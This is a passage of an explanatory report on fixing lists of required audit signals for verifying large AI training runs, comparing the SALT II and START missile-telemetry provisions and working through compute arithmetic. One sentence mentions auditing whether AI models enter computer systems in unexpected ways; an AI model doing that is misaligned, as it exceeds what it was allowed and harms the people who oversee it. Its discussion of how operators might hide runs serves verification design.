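# Specifying Required Audit Signals in Advance for Verifying Large AI Training Runs

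## What is being verified, and why the signals are fixed in advance

A required-signals list is an annex to an agreement that limits or monitors the training of large AI models. It sets out every record and measurement that an outside inspector is entitled to receive from a data centre, and the terms of access. The parties negotiate it before the agreement takes effect, much as the parties to an arms-control treaty settle in advance what inspectors may count and where they may go. Such lists are part of a young field called AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For AI, this includes attesting to the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer performed and how it used its chips.

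### Training a model and using it

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. The computers pass data through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring such runs, describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months to make thousands or millions of these adjustments. The chips are accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI needs.

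The engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly because a hardware failure could otherwise erase weeks of work. An inspector who has two consecutive checkpoints, and the data and settings used between them, can repeat that stretch of training from the first checkpoint and see whether it leads to the second.

Inference is the use of a model after training, when the weights stay fixed and the computers only calculate answers to users' inputs. Most chips that do inference can also train, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, so an operator's assurance that its chips do "only inference" needs a separate check. Visual inspection would not be enough, because the racks look the same either way.

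The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The measure is the total over the whole run, so the speed of the chips affects only how soon they reach it. Models trained with more arithmetic have tended to be more capable, so rules use the total as a proxy for capability. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) calls this proxy useful but imperfect.

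### A site, a rule and the two parties

Suppose a country has accepted a rule that anyone planning a training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) must declare it in advance and accept monitoring while it proceeds. A data centre there with 100,000 accelerators can do that much arithmetic in weeks, so its training runs could realistically exceed the threshold.

The operator is the party that runs the site; many papers call it the "prover". The verifier checks the operator's claims and does not assume they are true. The declaration is the operator's statement of what its accelerators are doing. For example, the operator might declare that 60,000 of them are answering customers' questions while the other 40,000 train a single model, whose total training compute will reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP by March.

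A signal is a defined record or measurement that bears on whether the declaration is true, such as a training log or an hourly reading of the power supply. The term "channel" is broader and covers any path by which information leaves the site or reaches the verifier, whether or not it is on the list, such as a fibre-optic cable or an engineer with a telephone.

The declaration can be wrong in two ways, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats as separate problems. Declared work may differ from its description, as when a run declared at 8 × 10^25 FLOP reaches 2 × 10^26. The operator may also have left work undeclared, perhaps on some of the 60,000 accelerators that supposedly serve customers, or perhaps in another building. Signals from a known site cannot rule out a secret one, so the paper turns to whistleblowers, national intelligence and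 other means to detect secret sites.

The rule in the example is moderate compared with other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would require an authority to approve training runs before they start, whereas the example requires only notice. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include some cryptographic proof that a run went as declared.

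One more tool needs explaining, because so much of the rest depends on it. A commitment is a short digital fingerprint, or hash, that fixes a record without showing it. Here are the opening characters of two such fingerprints, made with the standard hash function SHA-256:

```
hello  →  2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
Hello  →  185f8db32271fe25...
```

Changing one letter of a record to a capital gives it a completely different fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a record while keeping its fingerprint. An operator can give the verifier the fingerprint of a training log and keep the log itself private. If the verifier later asks to examine the log, the operator cannot substitute an altered version, because the fingerprints would not match. If the record is short or guessable, the operator adds a random string before computing the fingerprint, so that the verifier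 cannot work out the contents by testing likely ones. A matching fingerprint shows that the log has not changed since the operator handed over the fingerprint, but the log may have been false from the start.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to network traffic. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving the data centre, and the operator must be able to show later, on request, that its declared work matches that traffic.

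### The case for settling the list first

Some evidence exists only if someone decides beforehand to keep it. Training overwrites the weights at every step, so if the operator deletes its old checkpoints to save storage, an inspector who arrives in June cannot reconstruct what happened in March. Shavit's design requires the operator to store a transcript of each run, meaning the training data, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints, while the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The inspector then tests whether the transcript accounts for the snapshots. Both the transcript and the snapshots have to be recorded during the run. Commitments also have to be made at the time, because a fingerprint that the operator takes in June of a log from March proves only what the log looked like in June.

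Measurements have the same problem, because the measuring device has to be in place first. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Engineers could fit some versions to existing accelerators, but both sides must first vet the devices, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware around the chips. Checks built into the accelerators would take longer still. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expected sophisticated versions to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's chips. Shavit adds that buyers already hold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lack the security features his scheme requires and perhaps cannot be upgraded. It is much better to discover while drafting the agreement that a site's accelerators cannot produce a required record. Otherwise, the operator in the example would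 be in breach on the first day or would have to replace 100,000 chips.

The operator needs to know what it will reveal, because its weights, data and code may be worth billions and some of the work may be military. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. With a finished list, the operator can work out what each entry would expose and object before it signs. States do bargain over such terms. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number, the yearly quota of on-site inspections, characterised the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The two governments ended up with a partial ban.

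A request for new signals after an agreement is in force can also create suspicion. Suppose that a year into the agreement, the verifier suddenly asks for minute-by-minute power readings from one hall. The operator will wonder whether the verifier suspects a violation, and based on what intelligence, or simply wants to learn how the operator trains its models. An honest operator with secrets to protect may refuse, but so may a cheating one, so a refusal is hard to interpret. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over encrypted missile-test data under the SALT II treaty. An agreed list removes much of the ambiguity because the verifier is asking for what the operator has already promised. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can define non-cooperation as a procedural violation in its own right. For that to work, the text must make clear what cooperation involves.

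### The case against a fixed list

The risk of listing every signal in advance is that the operator can work out what the verifier does not watch. Shavit assumes an operator who would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator will look for gaps in the list. If the listed power meters cover the main halls but not a separate building with its own generator, the operator will put the undeclared run in that building.

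Keeping the list secret would help less than one might expect, because nearly every signal on it comes from the operator's records or from devices on the operator's premises. The operator would therefore learn what the verifier watches as soon as delivery began. The verifier can still keep its choice of samples secret. Shavit has inspectors examine a random selection of chips. A LessWrong post, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, applies random sampling to network links, so the operator cannot predict which link the verifier will sample, or when. Random sampling makes cheating risky for any activity the list covers. For other activity, the verifier has to rely on staff who report violations and on its own government's intelligence. Neither source depends on the list, and a sensible agreement would state that the list sets a minimum for what the verifier receives and does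 not limit what it may learn by other lawful means.

The other worry is that the signals will become outdated. Shavit concedes that his framework is useful only as long as the most advanced models come from large-scale training on specialised chips, and researchers disagree about how long that will last. If developers learned to reach the same capability with a tenth of the arithmetic, every signal at the example site could show compliance while the rule no longer covered the models it was written for. That would partly be a failure of the threshold rather than the signals. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a run stayed under some number of operations, which a verifier can establish, from whether that number addresses the danger. But signals can also become outdated themselves, because a new generation of accelerators draws power differently and old measurements are no longer a fair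 comparison.

These objections have merit, but they seem weaker than the case for fixing the signals in advance. The parties can amend an outdated list or cover a gap once they notice it, but they cannot record a training run after it has finished.

### Company audits and checks between rival states

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. Shavit separates domestic oversight, where a government supervises companies within its borders, from international oversight, where states or an international body check on one another. A national regulator can require companies to keep records and seek civil or criminal penalties against those that break the rules. If it left something off its list of requirements, it can usually demand it later, and a court may back it up.

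Between rivals, nobody has that power. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, notes that developers can interrogate a system they fully control, whereas an outside verifier faces a system run by someone else who is signalling compliance. The outside verifier has all the developer's technical difficulties, plus the problem of trust. It must also assume a more capable opponent. Shavit wants his scheme to hold up against government hackers, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the need to check jointly for secret "backdoors" in the verification equipment.

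Loose terms cause trouble even when evaluators and developers cooperate. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report from the autumn of 2026, describes outside evaluators working with AI companies without a common standard for access or report contents. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted gives 20 business days as the minimum an independent evaluation often needs. An evaluator with less time than it needs can narrow its study or withdraw.

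### Where things stood in late 2026

The most prominent American commitment is a voluntary White House accord of 29 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Leading AI companies promised safety measures that include independent audits. Officials and companies met again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and set deadlines for each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The stated purpose of the controls is to cover how models behave, for instance whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The reported terms do not specify any records or measurements of training runs.

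NPR reported that no law yet compelled outside evaluation; Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the bill in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their response to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 from people at AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want technical and governance tools that would make it possible to slow down if necessary, but are not asking for a stop or a pause. They acknowledge that tools for coordinating across the frontier do not exist yet.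 Fist and colleagues are unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they think their preferred way of doing it will be impossible without preparation now.

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then outlined two agenda items, an exchange of good practice in testing models before release and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent stressed their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese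 foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A search of the news from October to early December 2026 found no list of signals for training runs adopted by any government or company. A confidential one could exist, but the state of the technology makes that unlikely. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as no expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them start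 up again. Prototypes are under way. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware firm with a stake in verification, describes a pilot system that checks declared work by re-running samples of it and covers one rack of Nvidia accelerators.

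## The missile-telemetry precedent from SALT II to New START

No government or company is known to have adopted a list of signals for AI training, so the best evidence on how to write one comes from older agreements, and the closest case is missile testing. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to hide test data if doing so would impede verification, but in the mid-1980s they were still arguing about what that meant. In the START treaty of 1991, they listed the required data instead. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept a list but applied it to only some tests.

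### What missile telemetry is

A missile on a test flight carries instruments that measure things like its acceleration and when each stage separates. It radios these readings, called telemetry, to the ground during the flight because it is unlikely to survive. Engineers need the telemetry to improve the missile, but anyone with a good enough receiver in the right place can record it too.

Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a National Security Agency history, lists what American analysts hoped to learn about Soviet missiles: their range, how much weight they could lift, their accuracy and how their re-entry systems worked. The United States put receivers on land, ships and aircraft. One station, HARDBALL, was on Shemya Island in Alaska to catch signals from missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. The Soviet Union had the same reasons to listen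 to American tests.

After recording a signal, analysts still had to interpret it. Most telemetry carries readings from many instruments at once, and an eavesdropper has no key to them. According to Bernard, analysts had to connect a signal to a particular test, work out which numbers came from which instrument, and reconstruct the coding.

SALT II depended on this work. Each side verified the treaty by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, radars and listening posts, but some of the limits concerned properties that nobody can see from outside a missile. The treaty classed a missile as heavy according to its launch-weight or its throw-weight, roughly the weight of the payload it can deliver. It also set a separate limit on missiles of any type that had flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

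### The encryption clause in SALT II

Encryption became a serious issue in the talks after July 1978, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). That month, the Soviet Union encoded much of the telemetry from a test of the SS-18, its largest missile. American negotiators tried and failed that autumn to get the practice banned. On 21 December the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 and encoded the signals again.

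The next day, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reported that Gromyko had not yet expressly acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification, and had not directly withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. Gromyko did offer to let the two sides' standing commission consider disputes.

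On 23 December Gromyko accepted a modified wording and said he would recommend it to the Politburo. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, reported that Gromyko "did not contradict" Vance's statement that the July practice would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. The State Department's historians found no other record of the meeting. The American reading of the clause therefore rested partly on Gromyko's failure to object in a private conversation.

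President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists hosts the treaty text and the accompanying statements and understandings that the two leaders signed. In Article XV, each party agreed "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". A common understanding attached to the article applied this duty to telemetry. Each side could encrypt its test data, but neither could deliberately deny the data to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

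The treaty contains no list of the data that a side needs for verification. The omission made the clause circular in practice. Whether encryption was legal depended on what the other side needed, and the other side had good reason to keep that secret. Suppose that the Soviet Union tests a new missile and encrypts half its channels, and that the Americans had been using one of those channels to estimate throw-weight:

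1. The Americans protest that the encryption breaks the treaty.
2. The Soviets reply that the treaty permits encryption unless it impedes verification. They ask which data the Americans are missing and which limit they can no longer check.
3. If the Americans name the channel, they reveal that their receivers had picked it up in earlier tests and that their analysts could read it. They also reveal that they have no radar or satellite that gives the answer as well. The Soviets now know which channel to protect, or to falsify.
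4. If the Americans refuse to name it, they have accused the Soviets of withholding something without saying what, and the Soviets can carry on.

An honest party would also have had trouble complying, because a Soviet engineer choosing which channels to encrypt could not look up which ones the Americans relied on. He had to either guess or leave every channel unencrypted, which meant giving up a right that the treaty granted.

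The Carter administration saw the gap before the treaty was signed. The New York Times reported that some officials thought it would let Moscow withhold key information about new missiles. To remove the ambiguity, the administration told Moscow that the encoding of the 21 December test was an example of what the clause would ban. This was clever, because citing a whole test reveals less than naming a channel. But it settled little about the next test, in which the Soviets might encrypt different channels. Officials also disagreed about how much the data mattered, and some aides accused the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, of exaggerating their importance.

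Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, had a different complaint. In *Engineer Memoirs* (Rowny, 1995), a book made from recorded interviews, he calls the December 1978 deal a "Catch 22" arrangement. By his account, the Soviets promised not to encrypt any information covered by the agreement's provisions, then kept the provisions from covering what the Americans wanted. He objected to what the treaty covered, whereas the circular clause would have caused trouble even with the right provisions in place.

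Rowny opposed the treaty, so his account is not neutral. He asked to retire from the army on the night the negotiators initialled it, and he testified against it in the Senate. He also seems to overstate his case, since the treaty did contain limits based on throw-weight and on the testing of multiple warheads, and telemetry is relevant to both. Still, he identified a real weakness, which is that a duty to reveal whatever is relevant to the rules requires little disclosure if the rules restrict little.

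### Charges of violation and the Soviet reply

SALT II never entered into force. The Senate had not approved it when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter withdrew it from consideration. Both governments nonetheless said they would respect its terms, so the argument about encryption continued.

In a message to Congress in January 1984, President Reagan formally charged that the Soviet Union was violating two SALT II provisions, including the one on telemetry encryption (Reagan Library, 1984). His administration repeated the finding a year later in a U.S. Government report, which distinguished a violation of a legal obligation before 1981 from a violation of a political commitment since 1982. The report described the encryption of telemetry on new missiles as a continuing example of "deliberately impeding verification".

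The Soviets asked which information they had denied. According to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Reagan administration refused to specify, arguing that an answer might compromise American intelligence methods. The two governments had therefore reached the fourth step of the example above. The refusal does not show that the charge was false, and the commentary allowed that the Soviets might have concealed data deliberately, but outsiders had little basis for judging the charge. The commentary argued that encryption had made verification harder without impeding it, while the administration concluded that it had impeded verification. Both conclusions were possible because "impede" had no agreed meaning.

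### What START required instead

Naming the data in a treaty does not by itself solve the problem, because a list of wanted data also shows each side what the other needs. *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990), from the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the country's spy satellites, shows that American officials were still working on this problem in November 1990. National Security Council staff had asked which signal parameters the intelligence agencies would want if the new treaty defined them. The office recommended some, but it still preferred a general duty to keep telemetry practices "sufficient" for monitoring, with current transmitting power and modulation as the standard. A covering note reports that Admiral Studeman had advocated negotiating detailed technical parameters up front.

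When the government released these papers 29 years later, in 2019, it blacked out the recommended parameters, apparently because they were still worth protecting. A request for a minimum transmitting power, for instance, could reveal to the other side how sensitive the satellites' receivers were.

The START negotiators largely avoided the difficulty by asking for the whole recording. A country that receives everything the missile broadcast does not have to reveal which parts it uses. It also depends less on how well its own receivers worked during the flight.

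The full title of the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* shows that it belongs to the first START treaty, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Federation of American Scientists, however, files its copy of the protocol with papers on START II, a later treaty.

Under the protocol, the side that conducted a flight test had 50 days to send the other side the following material:

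| Item | What it had to contain |
|---|---|
| Tapes | A recording of all the telemetry that the missile broadcast during the flight |
| Summary of each tape | The missile type, test date, recording equipment and encoding, with an explanation where possible of any gap or poor stretch |
| Description of the data format | How many bits make a word, how many words make a frame and how many frames go out per second; the position of each data element; any compression or conversion |
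| Names, positions and conversion factors of certain parameters | Only those necessary to determine acceleration, the times at which stages separated, and the times of the commands and releases for re-entry vehicles |
| Acceleration profile | Figures for every stage at least five times a second, with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared where possible |

A frame is one complete cycle of readings, in which each instrument has its place. The format description gave many of the details that Bernard's analysts had spent years working out for themselves. It showed where each reading was, though not always what it measured. The launching side had to explain a reading's physical meaning only if the reading was needed for one of the quantities in the table.

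The word "necessary" therefore survived from the earlier approach, but it now applied to something specific. Whether the named parameters are enough to calculate when the second stage separated is an engineering question, and both sides can do the calculation without discussing their listening posts.

The protocol also covered practical failures. If the receiving side found a tape incomplete or too poor to process, it notified the sender, who had 30 days to send an explanation or, if possible, a new copy. Each side had to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of the signing and let the other acquire the equipment on request. A later annex lists the machines by make and model, including a Panasonic AG-1960 video recorder. This level of detail helps ensure that the tapes can be played and used as evidence.

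Each side kept some secrets, under exceptions with clear limits:

- It could encrypt telemetry in tests of retired missile types, and in at most two tests a year of a single existing type.
- Even in those tests, it could encrypt only data about the front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles, and only after that section had separated. Data about the stages, and about the mechanism that releases the re-entry vehicles, had to stay open.
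- It could store some measurements in a capsule on board instead of broadcasting them. This applied to re-entry vehicles during the plasma phase, when hot ionised gas surrounds them. The American Minuteman II had a wider exemption that covered the whole flight.
- It did not have to describe the format of telemetry that a re-entry vehicle itself broadcast.

The original protocol was detailed but still had gaps. For example, it did not specify when the acceleration profile could stop. In April 1993 the treaty's joint commission agreed that the profile should run until at least ten seconds after the missile had finished releasing its re-entry vehicles, or until the missile stopped responding to control signals.

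The dispute ended as the Cold War was ending, so this one case cannot show how much better drafting contributed. By 1991 the Soviet Union was willing to accept inspectors and data exchanges that it had refused in 1979. Perhaps the safest conclusion is that good relations made the list possible, and the list gave both sides something definite to comply with.

### The narrower exchange in New START

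The telemetry annex to New START, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, keeps much of START's procedure. The parties still exchange recordings, summaries and format descriptions, and demonstrate their playback equipment. The main change is that the launching side chooses which launches to offer telemetry from. For those launches, it must announce the frequencies in advance and leave unencrypted any telemetry it may have to share. For all other launches, it may deny access by any method. The treaty's commission agrees on how much telemetry each side will provide.

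The parties also exchange less information under New START. They do not exchange any telemetry that originates in re-entry vehicles, and the annex has no equivalent of START's acceleration profile or conversion factors. New START is stricter about format descriptions, however. START's 1993 amendments let a side refer back to descriptions it had sent for earlier tests, whereas New START requires a complete set every time, so that the recipient does not have to piece the description together from old files.

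The annex does not explain why the exchange became narrower. The most likely reason is that verifying New START depended less on telemetry. START limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, which the other side could estimate from acceleration data, and New START had no such limit. The selection rule fits this explanation, because parties that needed telemetry to catch violations would be unlikely to let the launching side choose which tests to share. Such an exchange can still build confidence and give each side some information about the other's missiles, but it is a poor way to detect cheating.

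### What carries over to AI training

A SALT-style clause would put the verifier of an AI site in the same position as the Americans under SALT II. If the clause prohibited the operator from withholding data only "where this impedes verification", the verifier would have to explain why it needed power readings from the halls that supposedly serve customers, and the explanation might expose an employee who had given it information. A START-style clause would already require the operator to provide the readings, so the verifier could ask for a missing week of them without giving a reason.

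The parameters named in START followed from a few physical quantities, and both sides could see why those quantities mattered to the treaty. A list of required audit signals for AI could likewise start from the quantities in the rule, such as the amount of computation in a training run, and then identify the records needed to establish them. Starting instead from what the verifier's instruments detect well would reveal what those instruments can do.

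A verifier cannot use a training log without knowing what its columns mean, and engineers often change their logging software. Each entry on a list of required AI audit signals would therefore need counterparts to START's format descriptions, explanations of gaps and early demonstrations. START's exceptions are also a good model because the parties could count them. An exception limited to "at most two tests a year" leaves much less to argue about than one allowed "where security requires".

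Missile tests are also harder to hide than training runs, so this part of the precedent does not transfer. The launch of a long-range missile produced heat, radar echoes and radio signals that outsiders could look for, although Bernard notes that American intelligence sometimes struggled to establish even the time or place of a Soviet test. If a tape never arrived, the other side would usually know it was missing. A training run happens inside a building, and a verifier who receives no records of it may not know it took place.

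The other side could also record a missile's broadcast and compare its recording with the tape. An operator's training log has no comparable check unless somebody installs an independent instrument or makes the operator commit to its records at the time. Handing over "everything" worked well for START but would be much harder for a training run, which can occupy 40,000 accelerators for weeks, while a missile flight lasts about half an hour. A complete record of the run would also contain the operator's data, code and weights.

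The physical layout of a missile also helped the negotiators, because the 
evidence for the treaty's limits came from the stages and the release mechanism, while some of the most sensitive secrets were in the re-entry vehicles at the front. START could require disclosure of data from the stages and release mechanism and allow some data from the re-entry vehicles to be withheld. An AI data centre has no comparable physical separation. The same accelerator can answer customers' questions at one time and train a model at another, and the log that would show which it was doing may also reveal how the operator builds its models.

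## Turning a rule into claims that signals can test

The drafters have to restate the rule as claims that a measurement could prove wrong before they can work back from it to the records they need, as the START negotiators did. For example, an inspector can test the claim "The site contains 100,000 accelerators" by counting them. "Operators must declare large runs" still needs restating, because no instrument can directly detect that a run is undeclared.

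### Five claims from one rule

Baker and colleagues adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. They set out two broad claims to verify, that the declared work complies with the rules and that there is no undeclared work. The first requires both that the declaration is accurate and that the work it describes is allowed, because an operator might openly declare a run that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices. The second has to hold both for known accelerators and for secret sites.

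Applied to the example site, this approach gives five claims:

| Claim | What it means at the example site | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The site holds the 100,000 accelerators on the operator's list and no others | An unlisted rack, or a listed accelerator that is missing |
| Run size | The declared run uses at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and no undeclared run exceeds 10^26 | Far more accelerator time than the stated arithmetic needs |
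| Run identity | The records come from the declared run and cover all the computation behind its weights | A checkpoint that the recorded data and settings do not reproduce |
| Hidden use | The other 60,000 accelerators answered customers' questions | Busy accelerators with no matching requests |
| Other sites | Nobody in the country has enough undeclared accelerators elsewhere for a run above 10^26 FLOP | Accelerators that left the factory and never reached a declared site |

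The rule also requires advance notice. A dated commitment to the declaration shows when the operator made it, and records of the accelerators' activity show whether the run had already begun by then.

An operator that wants to cheat needs to get past the verifier on only one of these claims, and will probably choose the one where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Excellent training records from the 40,000 declared accelerators do little to show compliance if the verifier doesn't know what the other 60,000 are being used for.

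However, small violations can add up. The operator could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a hidden run at the declared site and another 6 × 10^25 at a secret one, so that neither part alone reaches the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as testing each claim against half the limit.

### The arithmetic of a large run

The size of a run depends on the number of accelerators, their peak speed, how long they work, and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Accelerators never reach 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The example assumes a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and a utilisation of 40%:

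```
100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4  =  4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19)    =  2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
```

With only 40,000 accelerators, the declared run needs about 217 days to reach its planned total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To finish at the beginning of March, the operator has to start it by the end of July.

Engineers can also estimate the total from the model. A common rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are essentially the weights and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computers do about two operations per weight to calculate the model's output and about four to work out the adjustments. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which agrees with the declaration. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and then only that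 fraction counts.)

The first estimate depends on hardware and time, and the second on the model and its data. An operator that wants to understate a run therefore has to falsify both sets of facts and keep them consistent.

### When utilisation decides the case

Suppose the operator used 40,000 accelerators for 100 days on a run that it considered too small to declare. Both sides agree on the number of accelerators and the dates. The operator has complied if utilisation was 20%, because the run comes to 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but has broken the rule if it was 40%, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^26.

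Such a dispute is realistic. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering quality, although large training runs commonly reach about half of the peak. No simple measurement can determine utilisation, because the relationship between power use and arithmetic changes with the type of work.

The parties can also disagree about which calculations count towards utilisation. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. "Hardware FLOP" include these repeated calculations and "model FLOP" don't, so a run can be above the threshold in hardware FLOP but below it in model FLOP. An agreement therefore has to specify which measure it uses. The rule of thumb above gives model FLOP.

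Compute accounting avoids disputes about each run's efficiency. The verifier adds up the time the accelerators were active, subtracts the time spent on verified work, and looks at what remains. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours (one chip-hour is one accelerator working for one hour) are left for a violation.

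Baker and colleagues first describe a version in which the verifier assumes that the operator worked efficiently. The disputed run took 96 million chip-hours. If the operator can show only 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP of work, and a well-run site would have achieved 40% utilisation, that work should have taken 48 million chip-hours. The operator then has to account for the other 48 million, enough to do the same amount of work again.

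But an honest operator with poor engineers would fail this test. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that real sites achieve, rather than a theoretical maximum, and perhaps helping the operator to reach it. Between rivals, such help would amount to technology transfer, which might be politically difficult.

They also describe two alternatives that rely more on instruments. The verifier could estimate the hardware FLOP from power readings and limit how much recalculation the operator may do, which would make training somewhat less efficient. Or it could accept only those chip-hours in which the pattern of power use or data traffic matches the declared work. This second method combines well with the efficiency assumption, because a trick that makes training faster than the verifier assumed may also change the pattern.

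### How small a hidden run the signals must detect

A hidden run could use only a small part of the site. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 accelerators do 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which reaches 10^26 FLOP in a year. Those 8,000 are 8% of the site's accelerators, or 13% of the ones that supposedly serve customers. If better engineers raised utilisation to 60%, about 5,300 would be enough.

Signals that leave 10% of the site's chip-hours unexplained therefore cannot support the claim that there is no hidden run. If the parties adopt the half-limit buffer, the unexplained share must stay below about 4%. They also need to agree on the period over which unexplained hours accumulate, because 4% of the site's chip-hours would add up to the threshold in two years.

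The required sensitivity depends heavily on the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes much lower limits than the example rule. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and it would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the thresholds in three other proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table shows what each threshold would mean at the example site, still assuming 40% utilisation.

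| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Time for the whole site to reach it | Accelerators needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 42 minutes | 8 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on training runs | 7 hours | 79 |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime*: ban; *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*: licensing | 3 days | 790 |
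| 10^26 | Example rule: declaration and monitoring | 29 days | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*: ban | 289 days | 79,000 |

Under the MIRI draft, one accelerator out of 100,000 could cross the monitoring threshold in about nine and a half months. No accounting based on chip-hours could detect that, so the draft relies on much more, including inspectors with continuous access to the chips and a list of permitted training methods. The draft sets low thresholds because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave some room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10^24, would both have exceeded the ban threshold.

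Better algorithms are also a problem for the example rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arithmetic needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If the parties lowered the threshold at that rate, it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and a hidden run would need fewer than 900 accelerators, or under 1% of the site. Baker and colleagues expect measurements taken from outside the chips to be most useful early in an agreement, when a small unexplained share still does little harm.

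### What counts towards the total

All these calculations assume that the parties agree on what belongs to a run, which is less obvious with modern training methods.

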